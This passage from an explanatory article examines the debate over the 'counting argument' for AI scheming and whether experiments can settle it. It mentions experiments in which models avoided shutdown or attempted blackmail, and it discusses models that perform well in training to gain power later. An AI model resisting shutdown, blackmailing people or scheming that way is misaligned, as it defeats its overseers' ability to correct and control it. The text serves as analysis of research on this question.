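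Familiarity with the argument did not prevent misunderstanding either. Hubinger complained that Belrose and Pope could not have described his position in terms he would accept. Turner answered that if the real argument was about something else, its proponents should state it.

### Experiments and the conclusion

Experiments can show whether AI systems scheme without showing whether the counting argument is sound. Experiments in which models avoided a shutdown or attempted blackmail make it harder to dismiss the idea that a model might act against its supervisors, but they do not show that a model did well in training in order to gain power later. Evidence that a model seeks reward would not show scheming either, because Carlsmith treats a model whose only goal is reward as an alternative to a schemer. Even a confirmed case of scheming would not make the strict version of the argument sound,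 just as Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem was flawed even though the theorem is true.
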